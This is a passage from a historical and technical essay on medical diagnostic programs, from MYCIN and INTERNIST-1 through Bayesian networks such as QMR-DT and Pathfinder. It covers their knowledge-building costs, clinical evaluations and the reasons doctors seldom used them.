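Adding knowledge also took more work when a new entry affected more of the existing knowledge. In MYCIN, one new rule could change the program's advice through a chain of others. Suppose the program accepts a conclusion when its certainty factor exceeds 0.2. An existing rule supports the presence of a certain bacterium with a factor of 0.15, so the program ignores it. A new rule then supports the same bacterium with a factor of 0.1. The combined factor is 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.235, so the program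 now accepts that the bacterium is present. Every rule that depends on this conclusion can now affect the advice, including rules about which drug to give, even though the author of the new rule may never have looked at them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* attributed such problems partly to the lack of an explicit diagnostic strategy. William Clancey, a computer scientist at Stanford, ran into this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule about meningitis required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic, in that order. Age had no direct bearing on which bacterium was responsible. The rule's author had put it first so that the program would not ask whether a child was an alcoholic, but to a student it looked like a medical fact about the infection. Miller described the general fault as mixing established facts about infectious disease with instructions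 about what to do.

Clancey rebuilt the program as NEOMYCIN, which separated medical knowledge from general procedures for diagnosis. The medical knowledge included a classification of diseases and some causal links. One of the procedures was to ask whether a patient takes any drugs before asking about a particular drug. The builders could write such a procedure once instead of repeating it in the conditions of many rules. They could also correct a medical fact without accidentally changing the order of the questions.

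INTERNIST-1 avoided this problem because its profiles contained no instructions, but the profiles could still affect one another through the scores. Myers considered omissions especially troublesome, because the program assumed that any finding missing from a profile did not occur in that disease. Miller gave the example of tuberculosis and candidiasis, a yeast infection, both of which can spread through the body. Suppose the tuberculosis profile includes findings in the urinary tract and the candidiasis profile omits them. If a patient with candidiasis has such a finding, with an import of 4, candidiasis loses 20 points. Tuberculosis gains 4 points if the finding's evoking strength for tuberculosis is 1. The scores then shift by 24 points towards the wrong disease because one contributor was more thorough than another.

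Diseases that affect many organs had an advantage over diseases of a single organ because their profiles were longer. Myers's group had to divide lupus, an autoimmune disease, into separate profiles for its effects on the kidneys, the brain and other parts of the body, and then link those profiles.

These examples show that interference also occurred with knowledge that wasn't causal. They also suggest that it depends a good deal on how builders organise a knowledge base. NEOMYCIN removed one source of trouble without changing the underlying medicine, and the Pittsburgh group caught many omissions by comparing similar profiles.

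### Ways to reduce the work

#### Dividing it among many authors

If different doctors can produce the same profile from the same literature, a large group can share the work. Giuse, Giuse and colleagues (1993) tested for such agreement in *Evaluating Consensus Among Physicians in Medical Knowledge Base Construction*. Seven specialists in internal medicine, each at a different site, independently wrote a profile of acute perinephric abscess, a collection of pus around the kidney. All seven used the same 109 articles and a computer tool that guided them through the task.

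All seven doctors chose the same finding 78.6 times more often than chance would predict. Exactly six agreed 9.8 times more often, and exactly five 1.6 times more often. The doctors were most likely to agree on findings that occur in most patients with the disease, which are also the worst ones for a diagnostic program to miss.

The figure of 78.6 may be less impressive than it sounds, because seven people seldom agree by chance. If each doctor picked a third of the possible findings at random, all seven would pick a given finding about once in 2,187 times. Even if they agreed 78.6 times as often as that, they would all agree on fewer than 4% of the possible findings. If each picked half of the findings, the same ratio would mean agreement on about 61%. The ratio shows that the doctors were not choosing at random, but not how complete their agreement was.

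The study also gave everyone the same articles, so it did not test whether they would have found the same ones. The task was to build a disease profile, which involves fairly simple questions, such as whether a paper reports fever in its patients. There is more room for disagreement in deciding from several papers how an abscess leads to a fall in blood pressure, and by how much. The study makes it reasonable to think that many people could build another INTERNIST-1 together, but it provides little evidence about whether they could build CADUCEUS.

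#### Writing the physiology once

The better reply to the objection about labour is that diseases share physiology. Suppose 60 diseases and drugs affect the blood's potassium, which gives 1,770 pairs. A causal program needs one model of how the body handles potassium and one description of how each disease or drug disturbs it, instead of an entry for each interacting pair. KARDIO's builders gained even more, because one model of the heart generated all the combined arrhythmias in their system.

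How much work is saved by sharing states between diseases depends on the field. In the heart's electrical system or the balance of salts, many disorders act on the same few quantities. Skin diseases, tumours and infections have less in common, so each would need a largely separate description. The plan for CADUCEUS already included shared states, such as abnormal handling of bilirubin, and Myers still found the task too large. Even with shared states, the builders needed to know each state's time course in each disease, and the papers lacked that information.

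A shared model also makes each mistake more serious. If the description of the kidney's response to low potassium is wrong, the program's results may be wrong for all 60 conditions. But the builders can correct all 60 by changing that one description, as KARDIO's builders did with their heart model.

#### Having language models read the literature

Reading was the slowest part of making a profile, and language models can now do much of it. *Reframing AI for Rare Disease Recognition* describes a project in which these models wrote profiles of rare diseases. Two experts in describing patients' features assessed the profiles of four diseases, including myasthenia gravis, which weakens the muscles, and idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. They also assessed reports on the same diseases from the National Organization for Rare Disorders, an American patient organisation. Without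 knowing the source of each text, they rated it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, usefulness to clinicians, and how well it captured what distinguishes the disease.

This greatly reduces the labour of writing, although experts still have to check the result, and four diseases are a small sample. It automates the Pittsburgh volunteers' work but doesn't address the problem Myers could not solve. A profile can be accurate and complete by these standards without giving the size or timing of any causal effect. A test of a causal model extracted by a language model would need to check its predictions for patients with two interacting diseases, such as the potassium level in someone with both diarrhoea and kidney failure.

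Automatic reading of papers could make a person-century of work feasible and could keep a knowledge base up to date as theories change, but it cannot extract a measurement that no paper contains. If nobody has recorded how far bicarbonate falls on each day of a bowel infection, someone has to measure it in patients first.

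## Causal networks with probabilities

A program could use probabilities to rank the thousands of explanations that a search like Wu's could produce, but in the 1970s a full probability model of even a small field seemed to need far too many numbers. In the early 1980s Gregory Cooper at Stanford and Judea Pearl at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed that far fewer were enough, because most conditions have no direct effect on most others and a program needs probabilities only for the direct influences.

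A model of this kind, called a Bayesian network, is a graph whose nodes stand for diseases, pathophysiological states and findings. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it directly influences, and each node has a table of probabilities for its values, given the values of its direct causes. Szolovits and Pauker wrote that Pearl's formulation had a revolutionary effect on much of artificial intelligence. Geneticists had published equivalent techniques in 1975 for studying inheritance in families with inbreeding, but computer scientists did not learn of them until much later.

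### Why direct influences are enough

High blood calcium can cause both muscle weakness and constipation. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have high calcium, and that the findings occur with these invented probabilities:

| Finding | If calcium is high | If calcium is not high |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle weakness | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Constipation | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Writing C for high calcium, W for weakness and K for constipation, the network gives the probability of all three together as

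$$P(C, W, K) = P(C)\,P(W \mid C)\,P(K \mid C)$$

Before anyone examines a patient, the chance of constipation is 23%. If the patient has muscle weakness, the chance of high calcium rises from 10% to 40%, which raises the chance of constipation to 32%. If a blood test then shows high calcium, the chance of constipation rises to 50%, and the weakness no longer affects it, because weakness and constipation are related only through calcium.

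This network needs five numbers, whereas a full table of the three variables needs seven. The difference grows quickly as variables are added. A full table for twenty yes-or-no variables needs 1,048,575 numbers, but a network in which no variable has more than three direct causes needs at most 160.

The direction of the arrows also matters. If they ran from weakness and constipation to calcium, the network would need another arrow between the two findings and would again require seven probabilities. Either direction is mathematically valid, but arrows from cause to effect usually give a sparser network. Causal knowledge was therefore useful to the builders even when they only wanted a probability.

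### Two diseases that cause the same finding

A finding with many possible causes still needs a large table. If ten diseases can cause fever, there are 1,024 combinations of present and absent diseases, each with its own probability of fever. The noisy-OR rule reduces these to ten numbers. It assumes that each disease has its own separate chance of causing the finding, so the finding is absent only if every disease that is present fails to cause it:

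$$P(\text{finding} \mid \text{diseases}) = 1 - \prod_{i\ \text{present}} (1 - p_i)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that disease *i* alone causes the finding. If one disease causes fever with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5, a patient with both has fever with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The rule allows a finding to be attributed partly to each of two diseases. Suppose each of these diseases is present in 10% of patients, independently of the other, and nothing else causes fever. In a patient with fever, the first disease has a probability of 64%. If a test then shows that the patient has the second disease, the probability of the first falls to 17%, because the fever already has an explanation. It stays above 10% because the first disease may still have contributed. INTERNIST-1 could not divide a finding between diseases in this way.

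Some earlier Bayesian programs allowed several diseases but evaluated each one separately. Finin and Morris described MEDAS, an emergency-room program that covered 50 disorders and nearly 600 symptoms and calculated only whether each disorder was present or absent. In such a program, finding the second disease would leave the probability of the first at 64%, unless an expert had entered the second as evidence about the first.

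#### Diseases that cancel each other

Under the noisy-OR rule, an additional disease can only make a finding more likely. The rule therefore cannot represent patients in whom one disease offsets the effect of another, the cases that had motivated causal models.

Suppose severe diarrhoea causes low potassium with a probability of 0.8, and kidney failure causes high potassium with the same probability. The INTERNIST-1 vocabulary typically recorded high and low levels as two separate findings, and a normal level as the absence of both. For a patient with both diseases, noisy-OR puts the chance of a normal potassium level at 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so a normal level would count heavily against the right diagnosis, just as it did in INTERNIST-1's scoring. Noisy-OR also gives a 64% chance that the potassium is both low and high.

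Bayesian networks in general do not have this limit. A single potassium node with the values low, normal and high could have a table in which the two diseases together usually give a normal level. But someone would have to supply an entry for each combination of potassium's direct causes. Including only direct causes makes the table much smaller, but ten causes that can each be absent, mild or severe still have 59,049 combinations. Their probabilities would have to come from patient records, an expert's guesses or a model like ABEL's.

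### Networks that kept the physiology

Cooper's program NESTOR diagnosed the causes of high blood calcium. Cooper's *A diagnostic method that uses causal knowledge and linear programming* explains how NESTOR scored a diagnosis. The program traced every known causal path from the patient's findings back to the proposed disease and arranged the nodes in levels, with causes above their effects. If nobody had measured an intermediate state, the program considered each value the state could have and added up the resulting probabilities.

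Cooper criticised CASNET's formulas because they did not necessarily produce true probabilities, and noted that ABEL had causal knowledge but no probabilities. NESTOR was meant to combine causal knowledge with true probabilities. It did not assume that two effects of the same cause were independent unless the user asked it to. When the available numbers did not determine a probability, it calculated the highest and lowest values consistent with them.

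For example, if high calcium causes weakness in 60% of patients and constipation in 50%, the proportion with both could be from 10% to 50%. If the two symptoms occurred independently in these patients, it would be 30%. Cooper calculated such limits in more complicated cases using linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value that satisfies a set of constraints.

The ranges were valid but could be too wide to be useful. In the clinic example, a patient with both findings has a 62.5% chance of high calcium if the findings are independent once the calcium level is known. Without that assumption, the same five numbers are consistent with any value from 10% to 100%. Cooper acknowledged that when the ranges for two diagnoses overlap, the program cannot rank one above the other.

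Danish researchers built a much larger network, MUNIN, to diagnose muscle and nerve disorders. It had more than 1,000 nodes and about 2,500 links, and it could represent a patient with several disorders at once. It linked diseases to findings through changes in the muscles and nerves, such as a loss of nerve fibres, which alter the electrical signals that doctors record with a needle. MUNIN showed that a large network could still include much of the mechanism of disease, though it covered only one specialty.

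#### Long's heart failure program

William Long's heart failure program at MIT represented physiological states that affect one another in loops. A weak heart pumps less blood, so the kidneys retain fluid. The extra fluid raises the pressure that fills the heart, which partly restores blood flow. A Bayesian network cannot contain such a loop, because each node's probability must depend only on nodes that come before it.

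One solution is to give each state a separate node for each moment, so that today's fluid affects tomorrow's blood flow. But 100 states at ten moments require 1,000 nodes, and the builders need to know how quickly each effect develops. Long's group instead attached probabilities to the causal links. Their program searched for complete causal explanations of the patient's findings and ranked these explanations by approximate probability. Szolovits and Pauker noted that the program also used a patient's response to treatment as evidence.

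Hamish Fraser, Long and Shapur Naimi published a hospital test of a later version in 2003. The program listed more of the patients' final diagnoses than the physicians did, but a smaller share of its diagnoses were correct. A program can find more diseases by listing more possibilities, so this does not establish that it was better at diagnosis. The test does show that a program with a physiological model could produce useful suggestions for real patients with heart disease.

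### Pathfinder: one disease at a time

Pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes mainly by looking at tissue under a microscope. In one study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma, specialists changed up to 65% of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began work on Pathfinder in 1983 to narrow the gap between general pathologists and specialists.

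*Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) describes a program with more than 60 diseases, 130 features and 14,000 probabilities. Most of the probabilities came from expert judgement, with Bharat Nathwani as the main expert. Some were around one in a million, so the builders would have needed records of about a million patients to expect even one such case.

The group at first doubted that simple Bayesian methods would work and examined several alternatives, including MYCIN's certainty factors and INTERNIST-1's scores. Their experiments and theoretical analysis led them back to probability. The first probabilistic version assumed that features were independent within each disease. Later versions added links between features that depend on each other. In certain diseases, for example, abundant follicles (round clusters of cells) make damage to the neighbouring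 channels much more likely.

Pathfinder assumed that each tissue sample had only one disease. This is reasonable for lymph nodes, where two diseases almost always affect different nodes or different parts of one node, but it removes the problem of interacting diseases. The program also did not represent how a disease produced the features. Its extra links recorded that two features occur together, which is enough to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

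Pathfinder could also select the next question to ask, a task Patil had left for another part of ABEL. It calculated how much one more observation would improve the choice of diagnosis on average, then subtracted the cost of making it. This required values for the consequences of mistakes, such as treating a harmless infection as cancer. The builders found that using different values changed the suggested questions little but could change the best diagnosis substantially. They therefore let Pathfinder recommend questions and display probabilities, but not choose a diagnosis. Pathologists used a commercial version, Intellipath, in practice and in training.

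### QMR-DT: internal medicine as a network

The largest medical network of the period reused the Pittsburgh group's disease profiles. In *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991) connected 534 diseases to 4,040 findings with 40,740 links, or about ten diseases per finding. They called the network QMR-DT, for "decision-theoretic", because they planned to add a way of choosing tests and treatments. The network allowed any number of diseases to be present at once and combined their effects with the noisy-OR rule.

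The numbers came from three places:

- **Frequencies.** Randolph Miller translated INTERNIST-1's five frequency grades into ranges of probability, and the group used the midpoints: 0.025, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.985.
- **How common each disease was.** The group used records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. The disease names matched closely in only about 60% of cases, and the group adjusted obvious errors by judgement.
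- **Unexplained findings.** A finding can be a false alarm or come from a disease the program does not know. The group estimated the chance of this from INTERNIST-1's import numbers, after one of its physicians had assessed 44 sample findings.

Using hospital statistics could cause errors. The records listed 3,000 patients with primary aldosteronism, in which the body produces too much of the hormone aldosterone, and all of them were women. The program therefore gave the disease a probability of zero in men, which no evidence could raise. The group discovered the error when it ran the case of a man with the disease, and corrected the figure.

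QMR-DT left out some causal knowledge that INTERNIST-1 contained. The network had no links between diseases, so narrowing of the heart's main valve did not make heart failure more likely. It also treated every finding as an effect of disease, so a history of smoking, for example, appeared as an effect of a heart attack.

#### The cost of leaving out a state

Shwe and colleagues illustrated another simplification in QMR-DT with the example of an overactive parathyroid gland, which raises blood calcium and so can cause weakness and constipation. QMR-DT left out the calcium step, linking the gland disease directly to both findings and treating the findings as independent once the disease was known.

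The clinic example illustrates the error. Suppose that 1% of patients have the gland disease, and that calcium is high in 80% of those with it and 5% of those without it. A patient has high calcium, weakness and constipation. If weakness and constipation depend on the disease only through calcium, they provide no further evidence for it once the calcium is known, and the probability of disease is 14%. A network that links all three findings directly to the disease counts them as separate evidence and gives 57%. Its arithmetic is correct, but it repeats the mistake that the simple Bayesian programs made with retained water.

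The separate-causes assumption also fails here. Myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, can raise calcium too, so it and the gland disease may cause weakness through a shared state, high calcium. The assumption works better for an inflamed pouch in the bowel and a bowel tumour, which can cause bleeding through separate mechanisms. Shwe and colleagues knew about these limits and planned to add intermediate states where accuracy required them.

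### Why exact answers took so long

Pearl's methods were fast when a network had at most one path between any two nodes. Each node could then combine the information from its neighbours and pass on the result without counting any of it twice. QMR-DT had many paths between the same nodes, because most pairs of diseases that share one finding also share others.

Shwe and colleagues estimated that checking every combination of 534 diseases would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ years, even on a hypothetical machine 30 times faster than a leading supercomputer of the time.

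In 1990 Cooper proved that exact calculation in Bayesian networks is NP-hard in general. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is to find values for some true-or-false letters that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "A or B or C" and "not A or not B or C". In the network:

1. Each letter becomes a node that is true with a probability of one half.
2. Each condition becomes a node that is true when the letters satisfy it.
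3. A final node is true only when all the conditions are true.

Six of the eight settings of A, B and C satisfy the two example conditions, so the final node has a probability of 0.75. If no setting satisfied all the conditions, the node's probability would be zero. A method that always calculated this probability quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and these puzzles are NP-hard.

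MUNIN was sparse enough to escape the worst case, so exact methods worked on it. In QMR-DT the difficulty depended mainly on how many findings the patient had. An absent finding is easy to handle, because noisy-OR makes its probability a product with one factor for each disease, and the program can deal with each disease separately. The probability of a finding that is present is one minus such a product. For two present findings with products *a* and *b*, this gives

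$$(1-a)(1-b) = 1 - a - b + ab$$

The number of terms doubles with each finding, so two findings produce four terms and three produce eight. David Heckerman's algorithm used this method and took about a minute on a desktop computer when nine findings were present. Because the time also doubles with each additional finding, 18 findings would take eight and a half hours and 31 would take about eight years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle about ten more findings in the same time.

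#### Sampling instead of calculating

The group estimated the probabilities by random sampling. The program repeatedly drew a set of diseases at random and weighted it by how likely the patient's findings would be if those diseases were present. The estimated probability of a disease was the share of the total weight from sets containing it.

Drawing diseases only according to how common they are would have been inefficient. The rarest, with a probability of 0.00002, would have appeared less than once on average in the 40,000 draws QMR-DT made for each patient. The program therefore first used a quick approximate method to pick about 20 promising diseases, then drew those more often and gave them less weight to compensate. It kept adjusting this selection as the results came in.

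This made internal medicine manageable, though still slow, at an average of 94 minutes per case. The estimates also were not guaranteed to be accurate. Two runs usually agreed closely on the test cases, but not on many complicated hospital cases. The group later improved the method enough to get repeatable results on such cases.

### Testing QMR-DT

In a companion paper with the same title, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues compared QMR-DT with QMR on teaching cases from *Scientific American Medicine*. Of 62 cases, they excluded 21 whose main disease was missing from one of the knowledge bases and three that involved several diseases. They used another 15 to develop the program, which left 23 for the test. They also tried a simple Bayesian method that used the same numbers but assumed the patient had only one disease.

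| | QMR | QMR-DT | One-disease Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Correct disease in the top five | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| Correct disease in the top twenty | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| Time per case | 5–20 seconds | 94 minutes | 3 seconds |

None of the differences in ranking between QMR-DT and the other two methods was statistically significant. The group had achieved its main aim, which was to translate the old scores into probabilities without losing much accuracy. But every patient in the test had only one disease, so the test could not show the advantage of a model that allows several. The researchers also put QMR at a disadvantage by running it without the follow-up questions it was designed to use.

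The missing causal links affected QMR-DT's ranking in one case of coeliac disease, which damages the bowel and prevents it from absorbing food properly. The program ranked malabsorption first and coeliac disease 103rd. Its knowledge base listed malabsorption as a separate disease, so once malabsorption explained the findings, coeliac disease had little left to explain. With a link from coeliac disease to malabsorption, the program could have treated coeliac disease as a possible cause of the malabsorption.

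### Continuation or simplification

These programs can be seen as continuing the causal research of the 1970s. Their arrows usually ran from causes to effects, several diseases could share a finding, and the links had a clear meaning that CASNET's weights had lacked. But the programs can also look like a retreat from that research, because they replaced the explanation of how a disease produces a finding with a link from the disease to the finding.

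| Program | Field | What lay between disease and finding | How it calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| NESTOR | High blood calcium | Physiological states | Ranges of probability |
| MUNIN | Muscles and nerves | Changes in muscles and nerves | Exactly |
| Heart failure program | Heart disease | Physiological states, with feedback | Approximate search for explanations |
| Pathfinder | Lymph nodes | No states, but links between features | Exactly, for one disease |
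| QMR-DT | Internal medicine | Nothing | Random sampling |

The first view fits NESTOR, MUNIN and Long's program, but they covered narrow fields, as CASNET and ABEL had. The second fits QMR-DT, the only one of the five that covered internal medicine. Its breadth came from the Pittsburgh group's years of work on the disease profiles. The new mathematics made it easier to combine that knowledge correctly, but collecting more of it took as much work as before.

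Leaving out the states could also increase the number of links. If ten diseases can each cause the same five findings by raising calcium, direct connections require 50 links, while a calcium node needs only 15. But the profiles recorded how often patients with a disease have weakness, not how often patients with high calcium do. To add the node, QMR-DT's builders would have had to find or estimate those numbers, and weakness also depends on how high the calcium is. They could translate 40,740 existing links into probabilities with a five-line table, but they had no similar way to get probabilities for physiology that the Pittsburgh group had never written down.

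## Trials with clinicians, and why the programs were little used

Another explanation for the programs' limited success is that they fitted badly into clinical work, whether they stored associations, probabilities or causal models. Faster computers and more labour would not have helped if doctors did not want to use the programs.

When Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* in 1987, physicians were using few if any programs as consultants. The three thought that difficult cases required causal reasoning, and that by 2000 physicians might have a range of programs that could "greatly assist" them. Schwartz's 1970 forecast had also been for 2000.

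The forecast was about half right. By 2000 doctors could buy several diagnostic programs for internal medicine, but the main ones matched findings to diseases using scores or probabilities. Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, reported that simple diagnostic systems were everywhere but that no single one was widely used. Miller (2002), in *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, reported that the only widely used ones were small programs that interpreted electrocardiograms, blood gases and lung-function tests.

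### The "Greek Oracle" and Quick Medical Reference

Miller recalled that an INTERNIST-1 consultation took a doctor 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor first had to translate the patient's record into the program's vocabulary, which eventually had about 5,000 terms. Each term named the body part, then the finding, then any details, as in "abdomen pain right upper quadrant exacerbated by exercise". The doctor then typed in the findings and waited while the program slowly worked through the case. Running the program also required an account on the shared computer at Stanford, which was open only to people supported by a federal research grant.

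In what Miller called the "Greek Oracle" model, the doctor hands over the whole case and waits for the answer, like a visitor consulting the oracle at Delphi. Miller and Masarie (1990) argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* that this ambitious model was partly to blame for doctors' reluctance to accept diagnostic programs. Fred Masarie was a physician who wrote much of Quick Medical Reference (QMR), the successor to INTERNIST-1.

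They objected mainly that the model wasted the doctor's own ability. Few clinicians lose all their diagnostic skill when a case is hard. A doctor who has narrowed the choice to two diseases may only need to know which finding would separate them, so there is little point in spending an hour on a complete consultation. Miller wanted a program to act as a "catalyst" that helped with the step where the doctor was stuck.

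QMR answered most questions in seconds or minutes:

| The doctor's question | What QMR displayed |
|---|---|
| What are the usual findings in this disease? | The disease profile, sorted to suit the question |
| What could explain these few findings? | A ranked list of diseases |
| Does my diagnosis fit this patient? | The findings it explains, expected findings that are absent, and findings worth checking next |
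| Which complications should I look for? | Findings of other diseases linked to this one |

QMR still had the limits of the old disease profiles. For a patient with fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and mild anaemia, it listed 135 possibilities. The first, an infection of the heart's lining, was sensible, but few doctors would read the other 134. According to the 1987 review, such lists could remind a doctor of a forgotten disease but did little to narrow the choice, and a program could criticise a doctor's plan far more easily than produce one.

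Masarie left the University of Pittsburgh in 1990 to form a company that sold QMR, and a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation bought the company soon afterwards. Sales eventually faltered, and Miller suspected the buyers had too little training. At meetings of the American College of Physicians, the project team had found that even very capable doctors could not use QMR productively after a one-hour lecture. They needed to work on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them.

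This is plausible, but Miller had helped write the program and had reason to prefer an explanation in which it was not at fault. Doctors may also have decided that the benefit was too small to justify so much training.

### Tests on difficult cases

*Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared QMR with three other programs for internal medicine: DXplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases from real patients. The researchers entered each case into every program, using that program's own vocabulary, and compared its list of diagnoses with the experts' list.

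The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 across the programs. On average, only 0.19 to 0.37 of the diagnoses on a program's list were relevant, or about four to seven in a list of 20.

The programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the experts had considered reasonable. Each program also added about two diagnoses per case that the experts had missed and later judged relevant. These could help a doctor, but they came in a long list, so Berner and colleagues recommended the programs only for physicians who could ignore the irrelevant suggestions. The user therefore needed much of the skill that an oracle was supposed to supply.

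In a test in Calgary, Canada, two physicians who were not experts in QMR separately entered the findings of 154 hospital patients, using only the information available when a doctor first referred each patient. The patients had puzzling illnesses at the time and later received a proven diagnosis. The correct disease was among QMR's first five suggestions in 62 cases (40%) for one physician and 56 (36%) for the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. QMR's knowledge base lacked the correct disease in 17 of the cases. When those were excluded, the rates were 45% and 41%.

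For one patient, QMR ranked the correct diagnosis, an abscess near the ovary, 156th on a list of more than 200. Another patient had several complications of diabetes and arrived with fever, joint inflammation and failing alertness. QMR listed 85 diseases but not the bacterial infection of the blood and joint that was causing the illness. The Calgary researchers thought a clinician would have recognised the signs of infection immediately. Researchers wanted causal models for patients like this one, although nobody tried one on this case.

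QMR did much better when the user entered everything doctors eventually learned about a patient. In an earlier test on 27 published cases with complete information, it listed the correct diagnosis in its top five 93% of the time. The two sets of patients differed, but the amount of information probably explains much of the gap. Doctors most need suggestions early, before the informative test results have come back.

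### Whether doctors improved

Miller argued that researchers should test the doctor and the program together, since neither would work alone in practice. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) did this in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, with 216 participants at three American medical centres that had not developed the programs. The participants were equal numbers of faculty physicians, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. After training, each worked through nine of 36 difficult cases, first without help and then with either QMR or Iliad.

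The correct diagnosis was on the participants' own lists in 39.5% of cases before they used the program and in 45.4% afterwards. The net gain conceals changes in both directions. The table covers the 215 participants whose results survived:

| | Correct diagnosis listed afterwards | Not listed afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Not listed before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
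| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

Participants who had missed the diagnosis found it with the program's help 20% of the time, while those who had already made the correct diagnosis dropped it 15% of the time. The net gain was about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 consultations.

The trial may have overstated the programs' benefit, because it had no group that reconsidered the cases without using a program, and some participants might have found the diagnosis that way. Students gained more than residents and faculty, who would normally handle such cases.

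QMR improved a combined score for the quality of participants' lists by 0.45 standard deviations, and Iliad by 0.20. Iliad covered 920 diseases and estimated probabilities, while QMR covered 623 and used the Pittsburgh group's old five-point scales. So Iliad's larger knowledge base and use of probabilities were not enough to make it more helpful than QMR.

### Evidence from a causal program

All the programs in these trials relied on associations or probabilities, so the results cannot show whether doctors would have gained more from a causal model. CASNET's tests did not measure whether it improved a doctor's diagnoses, and ABEL had no clinical trial.

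The closest comparison is the hospital test of William Long's heart failure program. *Evaluation of a Cardiac Diagnostic Program in a Typical Clinical Setting* (Fraser, Long and Naimi, 2003) reports that six physicians entered their own patients' cases and wrote down their diagnoses before seeing the program's. For the 114 patients with full follow-up, the program identified 53% of the final diagnoses and the physicians 35%. But only 25% of the program's diagnoses were correct, compared with 56% of the physicians'. The two lists together contained 61% of the final diagnoses, so that is roughly the most a doctor could have identified with the program's help, and only by accepting every suggestion, including the wrong ones.

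Berner's group found the same pattern of useful reminders among many false leads in programs without physiology. Fraser (2019) later tested an established general diagnosis program on urgent cardiology admissions and reported results similar to those of a specialised heart disease program. If physiology had made the specialised program's list of diagnoses much more accurate, the results would probably have differed more, but a fair test would run both programs on the same patients.

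### Entering the data

Data entry was an obstacle for every program that relied on doctors to type in cases. Fraser and colleagues called it a common stumbling block and noted that most researchers avoided having physicians do it. The physicians in their own study needed about 45 minutes of training. For each patient, they filled in a long form, answered follow-up questions and sometimes completed one or two short forms.

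Causal programs usually needed more information than non-causal ones. QMR could record just that a patient had diarrhoea, but ABEL also used its severity and duration. Many of the heart program's follow-up questions were about the timing and severity of symptoms. The extra detail made each consultation longer.

Programs that read electrocardiograms did not need clinicians to enter data, because they analysed the signal directly from the machine that recorded it. Miller concluded in a 1994 review that diagnostic programs were most likely to succeed where laboratory or hospital systems already captured the data. Edward Shortliffe, who built MYCIN, wrote in a 2019 article, also called *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, that clinicians accept a computer's report on an electrocardiogram because they can check it against the trace. Persuading them to operate an advisory program themselves,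 he wrote, is hard. Interpreting electrocardiograms is also a much narrower problem than internal medicine, so automatic data entry alone cannot explain the programs' success.

### Missing electronic records

An electronic record could have spared doctors most of the typing, but few hospitals and practices had a suitable one. Szolovits and Pauker wrote in 1993 that perhaps the greatest limitation on decision support was the lack of accessible clinical data, together with the difficulty of fitting advice into a doctor's routine. They expected the problem to last at least another decade in most places.

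Each diagnostic program had its own format and vocabulary, so a doctor who wanted to consult a second program had to translate the patient's findings again. Even if the hospital kept computerised records, its computer could not do the translation without shared terms. Shortliffe gave the lack of common standards as one reason programs were so hard to move between hospitals.

The best evidence for the value of an electronic record comes from much simpler programs. In a 1976 trial that Miller described in 2002, Clement McDonald used a computer to send nine physicians reminders based on 390 protocols. One reminder, for example, concerned possible liver damage from a drug. The physicians responded to 51% of the events when they received a reminder and to 22% when they did not. The rules needed no broad theory of disease, and they changed what doctors did because the computer already had the data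 and sent advice without being asked.

At Vanderbilt University's hospital, where Miller later worked, a computer system gave doctors advice as they ordered drugs and tests. By 2002 staff used it for 625 of the hospital's 650 beds. Doctors already had to use this system to place orders, whereas to consult QMR they had to recognise that they needed help and stop other work.

### Liability

Legal responsibility would remain an obstacle even if the program were fast and had all the data. If QMR lists 135 diseases, the doctor investigates the first five, and the patient turns out to have the ninetieth, the patient's lawyer could point out that the doctor had seen the correct diagnosis. But investigating all 135 would be expensive and expose the patient to needless tests. If the doctor follows a wrong suggestion, a court may have to decide how much of the blame belongs to the program's developer.

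Miller, Kenneth Schaffner and Alan Meisel published an article on the ethical and legal issues of using such programs in 1985. The 1987 review *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* called it unreasonable to expect doctors to rely on a program that could not explain its advice, since the doctor remains responsible for the patient. Causal programs such as ABEL had an advantage in explaining their advice.

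There is much less evidence that fear of lawsuits kept doctors from using the programs. In a history of the Pittsburgh project, Miller attributes its difficulties to slow consultations, restricted access and poor training, and does not list lawsuits among the causes.

### Users and funding

Poor fit with clinical work better explains why the programs were little used than why their coverage was narrow. QMR covered most of internal medicine and still failed to find a lasting market, so broad coverage was not enough to attract users. The Pittsburgh group also built a broad knowledge base despite a lack of users.

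Low use could limit a program's growth by limiting its income. Miller observed that research agencies stop paying for a diagnostic program once the work shifts from new research to continuing development. The money must then come from the home institution, maintenance fees or sales. QMR reached the market with a knowledge base already built through volunteer work and research grants. A causal program of the same breadth would have needed far more work before its first sale, and QMR's sales gave investors little reason to fund it.

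## The turn to learning from data

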